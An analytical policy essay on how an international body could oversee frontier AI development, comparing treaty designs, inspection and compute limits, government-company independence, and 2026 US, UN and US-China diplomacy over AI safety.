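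Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set and monitor safeguards, and a separate partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train the models. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by big technology companies or by single states. But because companies would be partners, it would not be legally independent of them, and China would probably see it as an American project.

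Money would be another difficulty. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $100 billion would pay for CERN for about 60 years. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also doubts that the UN is the right host, because a few countries and companies have most of the expertise. He thinks a group of like-minded, technologically advanced states might do better, or a consortium of companies and research institutions with government funding. Either would be easier to start but would leave out countries that might build a rival.

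CERN's openness would be hard to copy too. Its physicists can publish everything because their findings carry little risk of harm. A laboratory that published the weights of a dangerous AI model would defeat its own purpose, so most of the world would have to trust work it could not see.

### Prohibition with inspection

If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, states could agree that nobody may build it yet. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty to do this, with the United States and China in charge. It would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets these limits, which its authors call best guesses:

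| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | More than 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Very small training runs | Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

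These limits are very strict. The draft bans training outright at 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using them but could not train them much further.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take about 18 days to do 10²² operations and five years to do 10²⁴. Someone could hide a group of chips that small, but it would be too slow for a forbidden training run. A violator would have to link many such groups together, and the draft bans research into training methods that would make this practical.

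The treaty would create powers over private companies that few regulators have. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could demand copies of the model as it developed and order a pause if it saw something worrying. Owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose use nobody could verify.

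The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods would soon make the compute limits useless. Checking compliance would be much harder than counting chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Tracking the most important ones may therefore be feasible, but it would be an unusual intrusion into the lives of people who had broken no law.

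The draft would protect employees who report violations. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops them from reporting, forbid governments to retaliate, and offer them and their families asylum abroad.

The United States and China would control the body. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council. They would appoint its head and fund it, and each could veto its decisions. Both would have to agree to any challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft takes challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty but reverses that treaty's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. The two governments' own intelligence agencies would partly make up for the power to block inspections, and would receive everything the technical body learned. As a last resort, members could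 sabotage or bomb a project that was trying to build superintelligence, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the enforcement into the chips. Its "Compute Pause Button" includes chips that need a renewable licence to keep working and hardware caps on operations. A developer without a licence could not start a forbidden run, whatever its government wanted. Regulators would lower the cap whenever better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less compute. According to the paper, not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

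*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Andy Burnham's government to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

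In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should not wait for "another warning shot" before they prohibit superintelligence. The strongest part of this case is timing, because inspectors have to control every copy of a dangerous model once someone has trained it, whereas a ban on training only requires them to find large groups of chips. A ban also spares inspectors from certifying that a model is safe, which they don't know how to do. But it would give up whatever good the forbidden models might have done.

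### The designs compared

Here is how much independence from companies each design would give the overseer:

| Design | Legal independence | Independence of knowledge | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership (Baruch Plan) | Yes | Strong, because its own staff would do the work | Strong on paper, with no veto on penalties |
| OPCW | Yes | Good at declared plants, poor at hidden ones | Through national law |
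| Euratom | Yes | Good for civil nuclear material | Direct, with court orders and sanctions |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partial, with a right to test models | Fines and sales bans, but weak before a model is on the market |
| Certification of countries | Only if national regulators have it | Mostly second-hand, from those regulators | Loss of markets and chips |
| Joint laboratory | Yes, unless companies are partners | Strong for its own models | None over others without a separate ban |
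| Ban with inspection | Yes | Good for large groups of chips, weaker for research | Very strong, if the United States and China agree |

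## Whether independence from companies means dependence on governments

Each of these designs gets its independence from companies by relying on governments. Governments fund the overseer, choose its leaders and usually have to open the developer's doors to it. This would worry people less if governments were neutral about AI, but some of them buy it, use it in their armed forces or are thinking of owning part of it. The objection to a treaty body runs like this:

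1. A treaty binds states, not companies.
2. A treaty body can therefore reach a company only through its government.
3. That government may be a customer, an owner or a military user of the company's AI.
4. So a treaty body escapes the companies only by depending on governments that want much the same thing.

Step 1 is nearly always true. The main exception is the European Union, which has direct powers over developers. But a treaty that works through national law doesn't have to leave everything to the government of the day. If the law let inspectors apply to a judge for a search warrant themselves, a minister couldn't stop an inspection by doing nothing. Parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

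Step 2 is right that an inspectorate depends on governments for power, but it overstates how much the inspectorate depends on them for knowledge. An inspectorate can test a model that is on sale, download published weights or buy satellite images of a data centre without any government's help. Developers can also invite it in, as some have invited METR, but if a developer refuses, the inspectorate needs a government's help to get in.

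Step 3 is a question of fact, and the United States supplied a lot of evidence on it in 2026.

### Early access that turned into licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers, based on secret tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

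The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not create a compulsory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute, and expected the courts to block any attempt.

Ten days later the Commerce Department got a similar result with export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter the company received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.

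The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their protections, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. By its account, officials had described their evidence only verbally, so outsiders had very little evidence by which to judge the dispute.

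Mythos came back first, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Fable returned for everyone on 1 July. Anthropic said it would let federal officials test its future frontier models before release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was describing political control, although AI researchers normally use the word for technical control.

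In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. His other main evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. The argument is convincing, though this system lacked the published criteria and appeals process of an ordinary licensing system.

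The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to see it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. If Khan is right, American officials had strong powers to compel companies but little knowledge independent of them.

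Secret rules are also easy to abuse, because outsiders who can't read them can't tell a legitimate restriction from a favour. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. It also imagines a president approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested, and blocking a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either happened, and the think tank accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

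For a treaty, the wording of the June letter matters more than the politics. Most international inspectors would be foreign nationals in any country they visited, so a similar order would bar them from the model they had come to inspect. The government could do this without leaving the treaty or even mentioning it. The unpublished framework might have the same effect. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such controls in advance.

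### The government as customer and military user

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA, which judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, therefore has its own uses for those skills.

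A government agency that discovered a new hacking ability in an AI model might prefer to use it quietly, while the developer and the public would want it fixed. The NSA has had this conflict of interest before. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years, until someone stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

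A large customer can weaken a company's limits on how its product is used by buying from a rival. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

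Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic in the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The Pentagon had made that designation under a different law, so both rulings could be correct. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

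According to the law firm, the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An inspectorate that could order changes to a model or have it switched off would have the same kind of influence, so a defence ministry that relied on the model could use this argument to keep inspectors away from it.

The dispute also counts against step 4, which assumes that governments and companies want much the same thing. Anthropic asked for a limit and the government refused it. An overseer that answered only to that government would have been independent of Anthropic but less restrictive than the company itself.

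### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace improvised controls with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
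|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

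As Hashim and colleagues observe, the MONITOR Act would turn the current practice into law. Developers would then at least know that they needed approval. The SAFE AI Act would intervene more in the companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July version would have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a developer's models, including those used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects. The November version instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's own plans include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors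 in the laboratories. A developer in San Francisco might therefore answer to two governments, and one could object if the other was too lenient.

All three bills would put the regulator in a department whose main job is to help American business. The IAEA also both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, but its promotion does not favor any one country's industry. A treaty body that relied on this regulator for information would depend on a department that also wants American AI to sell abroad.

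### Public or private hands

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the free-market R Street Institute, fears political control more than anything the companies might do. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that public ownership would threaten free speech and let officials' decisions replace competition and experimentation. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and a "soft" kind, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. The soft kind was already under discussion. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and senior officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about stakes or profit-sharing.

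Thierer published this on 8 June. Four days later, the government switched off two models without owning any shares in the company that made them. This supports the fear of political control, but it also shows that private ownership doesn't prevent such control. Thierer's preferred alternatives, broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, would restrain officials only if the rules were public and the courts enforced them.

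In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy oligarchs, and wants the government to seize the companies without paying for them. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. That law lets the president put government orders first and direct the supply of materials, but Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property.

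The plan also has a political problem. Ackerman objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State", but seizure would give the technology to that state. A nationalised Anthropic could not have asked for a limit on surveillance in the Pentagon dispute. Ackerman could reply that voters can remove a government but not Sam Altman. That is true, but an election every four years is a slow check on a secret programme.

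Dario Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, but he prefers joint governance to control by government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). His main fear seems to be that one party, public or private, will hold all the power. Anthropic's June statement similarly supports a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

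Anthropic's draft bill makes this position look more self-interested. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Ackerman adds that regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The draft was for discussion, and every industry lobbies, but a treaty body that depends on governments will still depend partly on developers if a developer can write part of the law that governs it.

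OpenAI called for binding national safety rules in September, a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presents this as a reversal. Judging by OpenAI's later case for shared limits, its main fear is that a careful developer will lose to a reckless one. National rules would do little about foreign rivals, and the White House framework doesn't address them. It leaves out open models, including China's strongest, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains.

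### If a state nationalised its leading developer

Suppose a country joins an AI treaty and pays a quarter of the inspectorate's budget. Its leading AI developer is privately owned. The government then buys all the shares and keeps the same engineers working on the same chips.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | The developer neither funds nor appoints the inspectorate | The developer's owner pays a quarter of the budget and votes on who runs it |
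| Independence of knowledge | Customers, investors and former staff provide some outside evidence | Inspectors can still count the chips, but secrecy laws may cover most of the rest |
| Power to compel | The government can fine the developer or close it | Only other governments can apply pressure |

The IAEA has worked under the second set of conditions since it began. South Korea, for instance, is a member of the agency and controls the company that runs the nuclear power plants the agency inspects. Safeguards are designed to detect cheating by the state, so it makes little difference who owns the company. An AI inspectorate built the same way would lose less than the table suggests, but a treaty that certified national regulators would lose much more, because the same government would then control both the regulator and the developer.

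The treaty could limit a government's influence over the inspectors. It could bar members from voting on matters about their own developers and cap each member's share of the budget at, say, a tenth. If a country paying a tenth stopped, the others would have to pay 11% more to fill the gap, compared with 33% more if it had been paying a quarter.

If a government controlled the model, inspectors could learn more or less about it than they would from a company. The government could open everything to them to reassure its neighbours, with no shareholders to sue over lost trade secrets. But if it had something to hide, it could withdraw the model from sale, leaving inspectors no public version to test, and could prosecute an engineer who spoke to them.

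Before the purchase, inspectors who caught the developer breaking a rule could ask its government to act. Losing that power matters if the company has deceived the government too, but not if the government is behind the violation, because it would not have acted anyway.

A government that bought half of a developer's shares would be harder to deal with, because it would still look like a neutral regulator. If delaying a model by a year cost the developer $20 billion in profit, the government would lose $10 billion, about 50 times what the IAEA spends on verification in a year. The official deciding whether to support the inspectors might also work in the same building as the official managing the government's shares.

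### Whether military projects would be exempt

Governments usually try to keep their armed forces out of this kind of inspection. The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states, and even a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than a bomb, such as submarine fuel. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating arrangements for this.

The same exemption would do more damage to an AI treaty, because one set of model weights can be used both to draft letters for a tax office and to choose targets for an air force, whereas uranium in a submarine's reactor can't also fuel a civil power plant. A government that owned its leading developer could call the whole project military. Even if it declared only 30% of a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips military, the chips exempt from inspection would provide enough computing each year for nearly four training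 runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Negotiators could limit the size of military models while exempting their use from inspection. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. AI inspectors could similarly confirm that no training run at a military site had exceeded the limit without learning what the model was for. They would need reliable meters on the chips, and such meters don't exist yet. They would also learn how much computing power the military had, which generals might consider secret too.

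This compromise suits a treaty that limits the size of training runs. It wouldn't work for one that required developers to prove their models safe, because inspectors would have to test the military model itself, including what it would do in a war.

### Whether an international body would check governments too

Supporters of a treaty body can argue that it would restrain governments as well as companies. The IAEA's record offers some support, since its staff reported against the governments of Iran and Syria, and in 2003 contradicted the United States about Iraq's nuclear programme. Member governments with opposing interests also make it harder for any one of them to get a report softened without the others noticing. Step 4 is therefore too simple, because depending on many governments that distrust each other is safer than depending on one, except where they all want the same thing, such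 as an exemption for their armies.

Inspectors can check a government only against the promises it has made. A treaty that capped training runs would not have affected the Pentagon dispute, because a government can use a model trained within the cap for mass surveillance of its own citizens. The treaty also would not cover a president who gave one political party early access to a model. Those abuses would remain a matter for national courts, legislatures and voters.

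Opponents argue that a world body would concentrate power in unelected officials. Voters choose a government, the government sends a delegate, and the delegates choose the agency's head, so voters have almost no influence over the agency. Many member governments wouldn't be democracies. The worry about officials replacing competition would also be greater with a world body than with a national regulator, because a developer that disliked a national decision could at least try another country.

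Company heads aren't elected either, and the Trump administration's secret framework shows that an elected government can avoid scrutiny too. But Americans have remedies against their government that they might not have against an international agency. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its cases. International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so a company that an AI agency wrongly stopped might have nowhere to appeal.

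The danger depends on what the agency is allowed to do. If it only measures and reports, as the IAEA does, it can embarrass a government but has little power to abuse. If it licenses every large training run, whoever controls its board can favour one country's developers. If it owns the only frontier laboratory, controlling the board could give more power than controlling most governments.

The power to compel is therefore the power an inspectorate most lacks, but it also makes an inspectorate risky to create. A treaty could divide that power among inspectors who establish the facts, a separate board that decides whether to stop a project, and a tribunal that hears appeals and publishes its reasons. Because appeals take time, the board would also need the power to suspend a project before the tribunal hears the case.

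## Whether rival powers would accept and enforce an agreement

The governments with the largest AI industries would have to agree to a treaty before anyone could set up such a board and tribunal, and they would then have to keep to it. Each will ask what it could gain by cheating, how likely the others are to notice, and what they would do about it.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains G from cheating if nobody catches it, and loses L if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is p, the state can expect to gain (1 − p) × G and to lose p × L. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain, which works out as

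p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 5, the other states need at least a two-thirds chance of catching the cheat. The figure rises with G and falls with L:

| Situation | G | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Cheating would bring a decisive lead | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Other states barely respond | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Other states respond strongly | 10 | 20 | 33% |

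An AI treaty could easily end up in the second row. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a "decisive military advantage" only if the new abilities came in a sudden leap and could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up, and G would be much smaller. A government's willingness to sign therefore depends partly on its forecast of how suddenly AI will advance, and nobody can check that forecast.

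Katzke and Futerman also think that advocates of racing overstate the benefits of winning. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it, and a rival might attack the project before it was finished. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that, under certain conditions, self-interest favours a moratorium.

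One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much reassurance a government might need. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% risk that China will build one. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement would not have to be perfect to change that decision, because the United States would hold back if the risk of China building one fell below 10%.

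Penalizing states that cheat is a separate problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force states to obey an arms control agreement. They rely on reciprocity instead, so if one side cheats, the other stops complying too. The cheat then loses whatever the agreement was worth to it, and this loss is largest for the governments most afraid of an uncontrolled race.

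But the other side must be willing to end an agreement that it also values. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. The history of the 1987 missile treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

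The percentages in the table also hold only if the other states catch the cheat in time to respond. If the cheat needs a year to gain a decisive lead, a monthly detection chance of about 9% gives a two-thirds chance of detection within that year. To reach the same two-thirds, the monthly chance must be about 17% if the cheat needs six months, and about 31% if it needs three.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster than it could have at the start. In the model, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival if it cheated at once, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. In month 19 of the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating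 starts to cost more than at least one of the countries gains from the agreement. The agreement could last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement if it cost twice as much.

Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each country wants, so the months are not a forecast. The direction of the result is more believable, and it suggests that a pause should limit chips as well as training. Gan tests a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Even with cheap monitoring, the agreement lasts only a little over half that long.

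### What inspection gives away

Governments could raise p by letting inspectors see more, but they often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow. Without this conflict, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open up until its rival was satisfied.

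They find the same conflict in three very different periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases show that governments have turned down inspection when they had little or nothing to hide. Other disputes also hindered the negotiations, so the cases don't show how many more agreements there would have been without this conflict.

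Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where a site holds other secrets and where the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work. Both conditions apply to a frontier data centre. It may hold customers' records, military work and unreleased models, and a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one.

Model weights make the problem worse. An inspector who examines a centrifuge can't leave with the enriched uranium, but one who copies the weights has the whole model. A government could use inspections to steal what it had promised not to build. How much an inspection exposes depends on the method:

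| Method | What it could catch | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | An undeclared expansion | The site's location, size and layout |
| Measuring power and network traffic | Undeclared training | When the site is busy, and with how much work |
| Repeating part of a training run | A false account of the training | Code, data and weights |
| Testing the finished model | Forbidden abilities | Abilities that have military value |
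| Interviewing staff | A hidden project | Anything else the staff know |

The first two methods expose the least, so governments are most likely to accept them, though they reveal little about what a model can do.

Some of the risk is avoidable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would be much easier for planned centres than for those already running.

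*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting data from AI chips with devices that both sides have examined, then analysing it confidentially on small, physically secure groups of computers. Inspectors could then learn, without seeing a developer's code or weights, whether it had told the truth about a training run.

Their plan has six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each should work largely independently of the others. If each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, all six would have an 88% chance. The first three need a lot more research before anyone could rely on them, but the last three need little new technology. At 30% each, the last three would have about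 a 66% chance of catching a cheat, just short of the two-thirds in the first example.

The 30% figure is invented, and the real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a state that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues say governments could become able to verify an agreement confidently if research on the missing tools makes significant progress, but they don't claim this is possible today.

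AI's civilian value is another obstacle to an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to curb military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected states to accept less costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but noted that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

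### The United Nations in September 2026

By September 2026 AI was a high priority for at least some governments. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders. The same day, President Trump rejected global regulation. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists these events.

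Trump's reason was that the United States is "leading now over China by a lot", as ABC News reported, and he intends to keep it that way. In Gan's model, though, a leader can stop for a while and stay ahead. The country behind makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it catches up, so a six-month lead lasts for 12 months after the leader stops. A larger lead would give the United States more time to seek an agreement, but still a limited amount.

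*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on Wednesday the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Altman said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

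AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. The first request is close to a treaty obligation, and the second to the work of an inspectorate. But neither Amodei nor Altman is reported to have asked for an agency that could enter a laboratory or stop a training run. ABC News noted that both men's companies had released new models in the week since they called for a slower pace.

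The governments at the meeting disagreed about how to govern AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. China's preference for open-source models would make inspection harder, because nobody can recall model weights once a developer has published them.

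### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping was in Washington the same week. On Friday the White House announced a channel with China for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both on Saturday. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

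The American and Chinese statements use different terms for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but a treaty would need one definition, since a rule on superintelligence in its usual sense might not cover any existing model.

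Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

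Checking whether a human was "involved" would be very difficult. The word could mean anything from an officer studying a target for an hour to one pressing a button every few seconds. To find out which, an inspector would have to look inside a command centre, which holds more secrets that a rival could exploit than almost any other place.

China has also proposed an international organisation. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks at the UN about an institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. As China then described it, the organisation would help countries coordinate their rules and give developing countries a larger share of AI's benefits, but it would not inspect laboratories. The IAEA also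 attracts members with practical help, so China's proposal could be useful groundwork, though in that form it would not change p.

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to agree on a global framework within a year. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to get them to meet that deadline despite American objections.

### Steps short of a treaty

Several smaller measures are under way or on offer. Their obligations are light:

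| Measure | Who is behind it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US-led technical standards, proposed on 21 September | OpenAI | Nothing, unless a government writes the standards into its law |
| Dialogue and incident channel, announced on 25 and 26 September | The United States and China | Hold talks and set up the channel |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents |
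| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi | Keep humans involved in military decisions, with no published way to check |

To develop global AI standards, OpenAI would build on the national AI institutes of ten countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya, and run the work through CAISI, the American one. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the standards would measure how much of a company's AI research is automated, specify which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and set common severity levels for incidents. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements".

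China is not among the ten. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that OpenAI made the proposal while Washington was sounding out Beijing about a hotline. The two efforts could therefore run side by side, but a standard that only American allies adopt would not reassure the United States about its main rival. OpenAI has separately promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop". That goes further than the September standards, but it commits the company only to advocacy.

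Even so, agreeing on common measurements first would help later negotiators by removing one source of dispute. If American and Chinese institutes scored the same model differently, neither government could tell whether the other had broken a limit.

Signatories of the Paris Call, which France launched, include Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outsiders may test its models, much as it could before.

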